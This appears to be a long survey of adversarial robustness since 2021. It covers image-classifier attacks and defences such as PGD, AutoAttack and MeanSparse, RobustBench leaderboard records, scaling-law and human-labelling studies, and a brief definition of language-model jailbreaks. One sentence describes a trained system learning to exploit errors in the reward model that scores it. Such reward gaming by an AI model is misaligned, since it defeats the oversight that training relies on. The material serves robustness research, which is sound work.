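# Adversarial robustness since 2021: image classifiers and language-model jailbreaks

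## The problem as stated in 2021, and the basic ideas

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to behave correctly when someone chooses its input to make it fail. An image classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories, may label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel nearly all of them after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Most of the early research was on image classifiers, but much of the recent research is on language models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for wordings that get past the refusal.

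*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) listed adversarial robustness among the problems researchers needed to work on as machine-learning systems moved into hospitals, onto roads and into military command centres. At the time, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, image classifiers still dominated research on adversarial robustness.

### The 2021 list

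Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google, and John Schulman of OpenAI sorted safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means noticing them. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, which are hard to write down. The fourth area, first called external safety and later systemic safety, covers a model's surroundings, such as the vulnerable software it runs on. They divided robustness problems into rare accidents, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt, and deliberate attacks.

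Adversarial robustness was the less novel entry on the list. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they had written the paper for an academic audience, and they counted adversarial robustness among the topics that machine-learning researchers already knew well. The entry is about a page long and mostly argues that researchers had been studying too narrow a version of the problem.

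Hendrycks and colleagues begin with detectors. A company may use a neural network to spot intruders on its systems or to recognise malware, and the network fails if attackers can change their behaviour to evade it. Defences, they wrote, were "struggling to keep pace with attacks". Yet most research at the time concerned attackers who may change an input only by a small, mathematically bounded amount (an "ℓp perturbation", defined in the next part). Real attackers need not stay within that bound. Malware can evade a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program, and someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it or distort it in a way the copyright filter's designers did not anticipate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore encouraged work on attacks that people can see, and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

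They also wanted more realistic assumptions about access. Many strong attacks require the full internals of the network, whereas an outsider can often only submit inputs and read outputs. They thought it might be practical to defend a system that its owner keeps private against attackers allowed few or no queries. In the conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter had argued more bluntly that limited access does not give security, because an attacker can build adversarial examples from queries alone or use queries to copy the model. The two positions are compatible, since the more hopeful one assumes few queries, but they suggest different defences.

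For defenders, the list includes systems with several sensors, such as a car with multiple cameras, where a manipulated image from one camera may not match the others. It also includes defences that adapt during use, since existing ones were mostly static. Other suggestions are more and better training data, new architectures, better training methods and better certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no attack of a given kind can succeed. The paper later extends the problem to learned reward functions. When one neural network scores another system's behaviour and that system learns to maximise its score, training rewards the system for finding inputs on which the scorer errs, just as a human attacker would try to do.

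Hendrycks and colleagues offered directions that researchers could start or continue "in the next few years", but they gave no accuracy figure or date that would mark the problem as solved. Anyone who says today that the field has advanced or stalled must therefore choose a measure of progress. The usual one is accuracy under small ℓp perturbations on a fixed set of images, a simplification that the paper warned against relying on too heavily.

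### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and changed the output of GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier. No pixel value changed by more than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. According to OpenAI's account of the demonstration, the classifier labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence.

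Text has similar cases. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports that replacing the word "this" with "that" changed a sentiment classifier's verdict from negative to positive, although the meaning had not changed. But a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can, and some one-word edits, such as changing "good" to "bad", ought to change the verdict. Text researchers therefore have to argue about whether an edit preserves meaning, whereas image researchers can state the permitted change as a number. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack on text classifiers that had to follow strict rules for preserving meaning. Under those rules, changing one or two words fooled the classifier on only 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

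A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker can see, and what counts as success. For images, the usual threat model chooses a distance measure and sets a limit, ε, on how far the altered image may be from the original. If x is the original image and c is its correct category, a successful adversarial example is any image z within distance ε of x that the classifier does not assign to c.

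Researchers mostly run these tests on three public collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger, and its images are closer to ordinary photographs. It has 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly resize its images to 224 by 224 pixels.

Each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit file each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Two distances are standard:

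- The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The common CIFAR-10 limit, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 numbers up or down by at most eight levels. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.
- The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square all the individual changes, add them up and take the root. With a limit of 0.5 the attacker could spend everything on one number and move it by about 127 levels, or spread the change evenly and move all 3,072 by a little over two levels each.

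Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why a change of eight levels in 255 can matter. An attacker who raises every number that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε, shifts the total by ε × m × n, where n is the count of numbers and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR image at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m. The attacker's changes all push the total in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, and took as evidence the success of their attack, which needed little computation.

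### Training against an attacker

The main defence follows from the diagnosis. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and have it learn from the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

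Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and δ is the change the attacker makes. S is the set of changes the threat model permits, for example all δ whose ℓ∞ size is at most 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most for a given model and image. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the developer could get this average close to zero, the model would resist practically every attack in S, including ones that nobody had invented.

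Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step looks like this:

new δ = proj( δ + α · sign(g) )

The attacker runs the current altered image x + δ through the network and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign of g for each of the image's 3,072 numbers shows whether a small increase in that number would raise or lower the loss. Using only these signs, the attacker moves every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, proj, then brings any number that has moved outside the limit back within it, and the attacker also keeps the finished image within the valid range of 0 to 255.

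*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) sets α to 2/255 and the limit to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the attacker takes ten steps from a random starting point. If a number is already seven levels above its original value and the gradient points to an increase, the step takes it to nine and the projection returns it to eight. A number three levels below its original value would move to one below. Ten steps of two levels are enough to move any number across its whole permitted range of sixteen levels. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, these steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

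To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that such attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

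### Upper bounds, lower bounds and AutoAttack

That 46% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness. A certificate proves that no perturbation within ε changes the answer, but an image may be safe even where the proof fails, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. In an invented example with 1,000 test images, an attack breaks 300 and a proof covers 450. True robustness then lies between 45% and 70%, with 250 images unresolved.

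By 2020, weak attacks had badly inflated the upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Some of the failures came simply from the scale of a model's scores. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions. But it makes the model look so certain that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this condition. Dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of its robustness.

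Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. AutoAttack became the standard test for image classifiers, and most leaderboard scores since then are based on it. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for every new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Because AutoAttack is fixed, an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence, may find weaknesses that it misses.

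### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer meant it to refuse. A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful outputs. Developers may train it into the model, as with refusals, or place it around the model, as with a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs and outputs.

A jailbreak fits the broad definition of an adversarial example because an attacker chooses an input that produces a forbidden output, but it has very little else in common with the image case. The attacker may write anything at any length, so there is no ε, and success depends on a judgement about whether the answer is harmful. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, places evasion, which includes altered images, under predictive AI and direct prompting attacks under generative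 AI. It also includes a misuse category for generative AI that it does not have for predictive AI.

There are three questions to settle from the evidence since 2021. The first is whether the robustness of image classifiers has stalled or scores have kept rising slowly towards some limit. The second is whether larger models, more data and more computation improved robustness, and with what trade-offs. The third is whether resistance to jailbreaks counts as progress on the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues listed or on a different one.

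## Public leaderboards for image classifiers, 2021 to 2026

RobustBench, a leaderboard that has ranked image classifiers by robust accuracy since 2020, is the fullest public record of progress against small ℓp perturbations. Its best CIFAR-10 score rose quickly until early 2021, then more slowly until 2024, and has not changed since. The leaderboard's rules for which defences may enter and which score counts affect what this record can show.

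### How RobustBench ranks models

To enter a model, its developers run the leaderboard's test code, which includes AutoAttack, and post the result on the project's code page. Most also release the model so that other people can attack it. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, the organisers accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The output has, in general, non-zero gradients with respect to the image.
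- The computation is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same scores.
- The classifier does not run an optimisation loop while it is classifying an image.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, and each condition excludes a type of defence that can make those gradients misleading or hard to compute. If a classifier adds fresh random noise every time it runs, a gradient from one run may mislead the attacker on the next. If it first solves an optimisation problem to clean up the image, the attacker has to compute gradients through every step of the solution. In either case, AutoAttack may fail even though the classifier is not robust. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, except where they come with a mathematical guarantee.

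RobustBench's conditions make one automated test reasonably trustworthy, but they also limit which defences the leaderboard covers. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called for defences that adapt during use, many of which would break the rule against optimisation loops. The leaderboard therefore mostly measures progress on fixed networks.

Each RobustBench entry gives a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest score from any accepted evaluation. RobustBench ranks models by the second figure. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a lower one, so a model can lose its rank years after publication. One defence from 2020 scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but its best known accuracy is 7.40%, found by running the query-only Square Attack with 30 restarts alongside a gradient attack. Ranking by the lowest figure is the right choice because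 measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

### CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks

The table gives the successive records at ε = 8/255, by best known robust accuracy, in the copy of RobustBench from April 2026.

| Publication of the record model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
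| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| Early 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is the model of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept 46% accuracy under attack in their own tests. The record rose by 22.52 points in the roughly three years from that model to March 2021, or 7.5 points a year (about six if counted from their 2017 preprint). It rose by another 7.15 points in the roughly three years from March 2021 to 2024, or 2.4 points a year. The average since 2021 is 1.4 points a year if the two years without a new record are included.

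Measuring progress in percentage points makes the early years look somewhat better, because a weak model has more room to improve. Robust error, the share of test images that the attacked model gets wrong, fell from 55.96% to 33.44% by March 2021 and then to 26.29% by 2024. The second fall removed 21% of the error that remained in 2021. Researchers removed about 16% of the remaining error per year before 2021 and about 8% per year between 2021 and 2024. Progress slowed by half on this measure, compared with two thirds in percentage points.

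The 2024 model misclassifies 6.32% of the images before anyone alters them, and these also count against its robust accuracy. Attacks cause the other 20 percentage points of error, down from nearly 26 in March 2021.

The record also stalled before, when no model beat the March 2021 score for almost two years, but three new records then followed within about 18 months. A two-year plateau is therefore weak evidence that scores have reached a limit.

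### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The other tables have different histories. The scores below are the best at each of four dates, based on publication dates and best known accuracies from RobustBench and from the copy of its tables on Croce and colleagues' software page in May 2026.

| Test | End of 2020 | March 2021 | End of 2023 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 65.87% | 66.56% | 71.07% | 73.71% |
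| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 80.53% | 82.32% | 84.97% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 36.88% | 36.88% | 42.66% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 38.14% | 38.14% | 59.68% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-100, the current leader dates from early 2023. RobustBench lists its AutoAttack score as 42.67% and its best known accuracy as 42.66%, because a newer attack broke one more of the 10,000 test images. The small gap suggests that AutoAttack is a reliable test of ordinary adversarially trained networks. But the model still fails on more than half of the images, while the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter at the same ε.

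Progress on ImageNet did not slow after 2021. The attacker's limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. The best score rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 38.14% in 2020 and 47.60% in September 2022. In February 2023, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) raised it to 59.56% with Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The best score thus rose by over 21 points between 2020 and early 2023, about as much as it did on CIFAR-10 between 2018 and 2021.

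Researchers came to ImageNet late. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, noted that most work on adversarial training had used older networks and low-resolution images. They found that small changes mattered a lot, especially replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a stack of convolutions. Later in 2023 a Swin-L model reached 59.68%, which remains the best score in RobustBench's ImageNet table. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so the model's lead of 0.12 points amounts to six images.

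### MeanSparse and its correction

In June 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) appeared to set new records on all four tests. The method starts with a network that someone else has adversarially trained, leaves its weights alone, and inserts a simple operation before each activation function, the step at which a layer transforms the values it has computed.

The operation works on one channel of the network at a time. A pass over the training set gives the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. When the network later classifies an image, the operation replaces any value within α·σ of the mean with the mean itself, and leaves every other value as it was:

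output = μ if |input − μ| ≤ α·σ, and output = input otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and α is 0.25, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2.0, so an attacker who moves a value from 2.1 to 2.2 has no effect. Amini and colleagues reasoned that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the image, so flattening them should hurt the attacker more than it hurts the classifier. In their tests of the 73.71% model, clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.68% to 93.63%, while the AutoAttack score rose to 75.28%.

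A flat stretch has a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows gradients gets no signal from any value inside the band, even though a slightly larger push, from 2.2 to 2.3 in the example, makes the output jump from 2.0 to 2.3. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients, but reported that the improvement held up against attacks that use no gradients. They also designed an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the inserted operations, which lowered robust accuracy slightly but left most of the improvement in place.

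A better adaptive attack removed the improvement. RobustBench attributes its lower figure to the two PGD variants that AutoAttack already contains, with one alteration. The attacker runs the real network forwards, but when computing the gradient substitutes a smooth function for the flat operation, so that a signal gets through. Under this attack the 75.28% became 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. The same reversal appears on every test:

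| Original network | Original score | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, late-2023 record model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

A sixth version, built on an ImageNet model that scored 58.48%, ended at 58.22%. These results show no sign of a benefit from MeanSparse, but several of the deficits are well under a point, so they don't establish that it makes networks much worse.

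In an earlier case, a 2021 defence built on the March 2021 record model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% on images generated by attacking the original model. RobustBench marks the defence's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, but it has no such mark on MeanSparse, so the automatic warning misses some cases. Developers' own adaptive tests also miss some. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that improved attacks defeated all thirteen defences it examined, although nearly all of their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

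The superseded scores are still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, ranks models by AutoAttack score and names MeanSparse the most robust on all four tests. RobustBench already had the lower figures by April. Relying on the *VanillaBench* ranking would overstate the CIFAR-10 record by 1.57 points and the ImageNet record by 2.44 points.

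A newer claim may have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a module to the 73.71% model and reported 76.4% robust accuracy, against 74.1% for the original under the same attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The module compares each image with averages computed partly from the other images in the same batch, so the prediction for one image can depend on the others. Wang recognised that this design obscures gradients and built special attacks using smoother substitute models to compensate. Most defence papers take less care, but Amini and colleagues had also tested their method adaptively, and Wang's claimed gain of 2.3 points is about the size of the one that disappeared. Wang's model isn't on RobustBench, and until other researchers have attacked it, 73.71% remains the better figure to rely on.

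### What robust models lose in clean accuracy

Bunzel's mistake about the leader barely affects his main results, which concern clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would achieve, so a reader who sees 84% cannot tell whether the training lowered accuracy by two points or ten. For each of the 186 robust models in RobustBench's four tests, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of a "vanilla" model, one trained without attacks, from that of the robust model.

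The answer depends heavily on which vanilla model serves as the reference, so he used several. He took four from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results: the best vanilla model for each set of images, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available in the year the robust model appeared. He also looked up the accuracy of a vanilla model with the same architecture as the robust one, or with a related architecture when nobody had published that number. He could match 184 models this way, 94 of them using a related architecture.

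| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best vanilla model | Points below the same or a related architecture | Points below, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

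The comparison with the best vanilla model overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the two models may also differ in size, design and training data. Bunzel tried to control for data by repeating the comparison without models that used extra images, but the best vanilla model on each test stayed the same. On ImageNet it was CoCa, with 91.00% accuracy, which the filter evidently missed, since its developers had trained it on enormous collections of outside images.

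Comparing models with matching architectures gives a fairer estimate, roughly four to fourteen points if only exact matches count. It is still rough because the training recipes differ and only ten of the CIFAR-100 models have an exact match. The averages also include many old models. One CIFAR-10 entry, a small network designed to be provably robust, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

More robust models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks score an average of 5.85 points below the best vanilla model, about half the average gap for the whole table. The corresponding gaps are 13.06 points on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models also rose from 62.56% for 2019 models to 77.35% for 2024 models.

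Researchers therefore haven't raised robust accuracy by giving up more and more clean accuracy. Some recent work even aims to improve clean accuracy, and a chart of robust accuracy alone would miss that progress. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, scores 41.80% on CIFAR-100 under attack, less than a percentage point below the leader. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 83.08%, compared with 75.22% for the leader.

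### Why the tables stop in 2024

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench had no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. A month later, the tables on the software page had no entry newer than 2024 for any of the four tests. In July, Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. This could mean that methods have stopped improving or that researchers have stopped submitting them.

New entries became less frequent well before the record stopped improving. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table lists 25 models published in 2020, 23 in 2021, 17 in 2022, four in 2023, ten in 2024 (from six papers) and none since. If researchers had tried hard and failed to beat the record, they might still have added a steady supply of entries below it, as they did in 2021 and 2022.

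It is also possible that the organisers stopped processing submissions. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed the last change to the leaderboard's code as 31 March 2025. But it counted only six open issues. Developers submit models by opening an issue, so there was no long queue of models waiting to be added.

Research on defences has continued outside the leaderboards. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* both came out in June 2026. The second reports gains on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, which are much smaller than the record-holding networks. A method tested only on these smaller networks could be a real improvement without coming near the top of the table. A clearer omission is AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained far larger models on far more images and reported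 robust accuracy on ImageNet about eleven points above the table's best entry. The table's lack of progress on ImageNet since 2023 is therefore partly due to missing results.

CIFAR-10 offers better evidence that progress in the methods themselves has slowed. The March 2021 record model used extra real images for training, and later record models used synthetic ones, 50 million for each of the 2023 models and 300 million for the 2024 model. Among the entries RobustBench lists as using neither, the best score rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. Without more images, new training methods and architectures therefore added less than one percentage point in about four years.

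The number of added images does not explain all of the improvement. The same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, reached 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million. The 2023 paper credited better image generators, which are an improvement in method even though the classifier's design did not change.

A re-test could help show whether the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has fallen out of use or methods have stopped improving. It would cover the CIFAR-10 models that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 but never submitted, running AutoAttack on each at ε = 8/255 and then an attack designed for that model. Several scores above 73.71% would mean that the leaderboard had fallen out of use. If none came close, the number of serious attempts would matter, because a record can stand for years when nobody does a training run large enough to beat it. The re-test would then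 need to compare old and new methods by training the same network on the same images with the same amount of computation. If the newer methods still did no better, that would be good evidence that methods had stopped improving. Wang was looking for strong models to build on and chose the top one from 2024, which may reflect the state of CIFAR-10 in mid-2026.

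## Scaling experiments and human tests on images

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did more than 200 training runs to learn how robustness depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of its training images. They used the results to choose the settings for the model that set the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%. The results also implied that the same method would level off at about 90%, however much computation it used.

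### A scaling law for adversarial training

The experiment used eight WideResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic ones. They ran three image generators at various settings to get seven levels of image quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 35.54 to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and zero means a perfect match. The training sets held 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million images for four of the quality levels, and at most 30 million for the other three. Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger set always meant more distinct images.

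They then fitted a formula for the loss L on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. Each term stands for a different source of error:

- A/N^α is the loss from having too small a network. The fitted values are A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so doubling the parameters removes about 15% of this term.
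- B′/D^β is the loss from having too few images. With β = 0.23, doubling the images also removes about 15% of it.
- E′ is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality.

The quality of the images enters through the last two terms:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise the floor. They also shrink B′, which means that adding more of them helps less.

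The record model has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the size term is 0.059, the data term is 0.075 and the floor is 0.561, for a total loss of about 0.70. The floor makes up four fifths of that loss, and a larger model or more data of the same quality would not reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into PGD accuracy, which predicts just under 74% for this model. Its measured AutoAttack score was 73.71%. PGD scores are usually about a point higher than AutoAttack scores, so the prediction was roughly one point too low.

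The scaling law also predicted losses well on two sets of synthetic images not used to fit it. It was less accurate for the lowest-quality images. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded small networks trained on very large sets from the fit.

The most useful practical result was that earlier networks were too large and were trained on too few images. The early-2023 record model had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. A network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training computation. Part of the progress after 2023 came from dividing computation better between network size and number of training images.

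More computation also helps, but slowly. According to the formula, ten times as much computation, divided well between model size and data, removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The record model would gain a little over two percentage points from this, and the next tenfold increase would add less.

### The ceiling near 90%

The predicted limit on accuracy is calculated from the floor. Perfect synthetic images would give a floor of 0.48, which the straight line converts to 89.8% accuracy, but nobody has such images. The best ones in the experiment give a floor of 0.56 and a limit of about 84%, so closing the six-point gap would require better image generators.

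Both figures extrapolate a long way. The straight line has to hold down to a loss of 0.48, but the record model's loss is about 0.70. The estimate also depends on the form of the equation. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a more complicated version that could also fit the worst images, and its loss floor for perfect images was 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the same straight line. The ceiling is therefore better stated as the high eighties than as exactly 90%.

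They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for the record model. The published constants imply that the best network for this budget would have a few trillion parameters, train on tens of trillions of 32-by-32 images, and reach about 89% accuracy. The curve is so flat that a small error in its floor changes the estimated budget by orders of magnitude. The safer conclusion is that scaling up this recipe alone is not a practical way to reach 90%.

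The formula describes WideResNets under one kind of adversarial training. Unlike the theorems about model size and robustness, it can't rule out that a different architecture or training method would have a lower floor.

### What people saw in the attacked images

A limit below 100% could reflect flaws in the networks or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their record model got wrong. Three team members sorted the images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same. The three people then sorted the unaltered versions.

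On average, the people correctly labeled 64% of the attacked images, a quarter lower than their accuracy on the unaltered ones. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. If people correctly labeled all 7,371 attacked images that the record model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Some attacks changed what the picture appeared to show, in one case making a horse look like a dog. A small ℓ∞ limit is meant to prevent this, but changing every colour value in a tiny image by up to eight levels is enough to alter edges, textures and colours. Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to do so, because these networks are trained to ignore the patterns that fool ordinary networks but mean nothing to people, so the attacker has to make changes that people also notice.

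Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object of the right class.

The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. The paper's figure of about 10% comes from the average person's error rate of 9.5%, which also includes images that one person got wrong and others got right. By either figure, 100% accuracy is the wrong target, because a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture that people take for a dog.

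But the network still falls well short of human performance, even with the lower target. With the invalid images excluded, the record model scores 79.49% and humans an estimated 96.46%. That 17-point gap is almost the same as it was with those images included. Nearly three quarters of the model's failures were on images that still matched their labels.

There are several reasons to treat the human figures as rough:

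- All three people belonged to the research team and already knew the dataset.
- Nobody checked the assumption that people would get the other 7,371 images right, so 90.46% is probably somewhat too high.
- People also got more than one in ten of the unaltered versions wrong, so some of the "invalid" images may have been unclear before the attack.
- The attack targeted the network. An attacker who could optimise images against a particular person might do more damage, so 90.46% isn't a human robust accuracy.

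The invalid images are also specific to this model, and attacks on a more robust one might produce even more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human estimate and their scaling law agree on about 90%. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the human estimate comes from three labellers and the scaling law's fitted limit moves by three points when the equation changes.

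### Whether robust models categorise as people do

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial training makes networks see as people do, as any mistakes they share with people might suggest. It used images designed to make robust networks disagree with one another.

Researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two confidently classified differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people recruited online then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

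On the images made to target it, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' agreement had to average 50% across the four, because the two networks targeted by an image always disagree and a participant must side with one of them. But none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated the case where one network did match the average person, that network scored about 86%.

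Their results for 17 other robust models from RobustBench are easier to interpret, because the images did not target these models. On average, a model agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, so these networks share something with human vision, but two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models' agreement with participants did not correlate significantly with parameter count, clean accuracy or robust accuracy, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

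Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training images, and these generated pictures are not within a small distance of any natural photograph. The mismatch is therefore not a failure of ℓp robustness. The 2021 complaint about small perturbations was partly about this limitation, and higher leaderboard scores don't appear to fix it.

### Vision transformers on CIFAR

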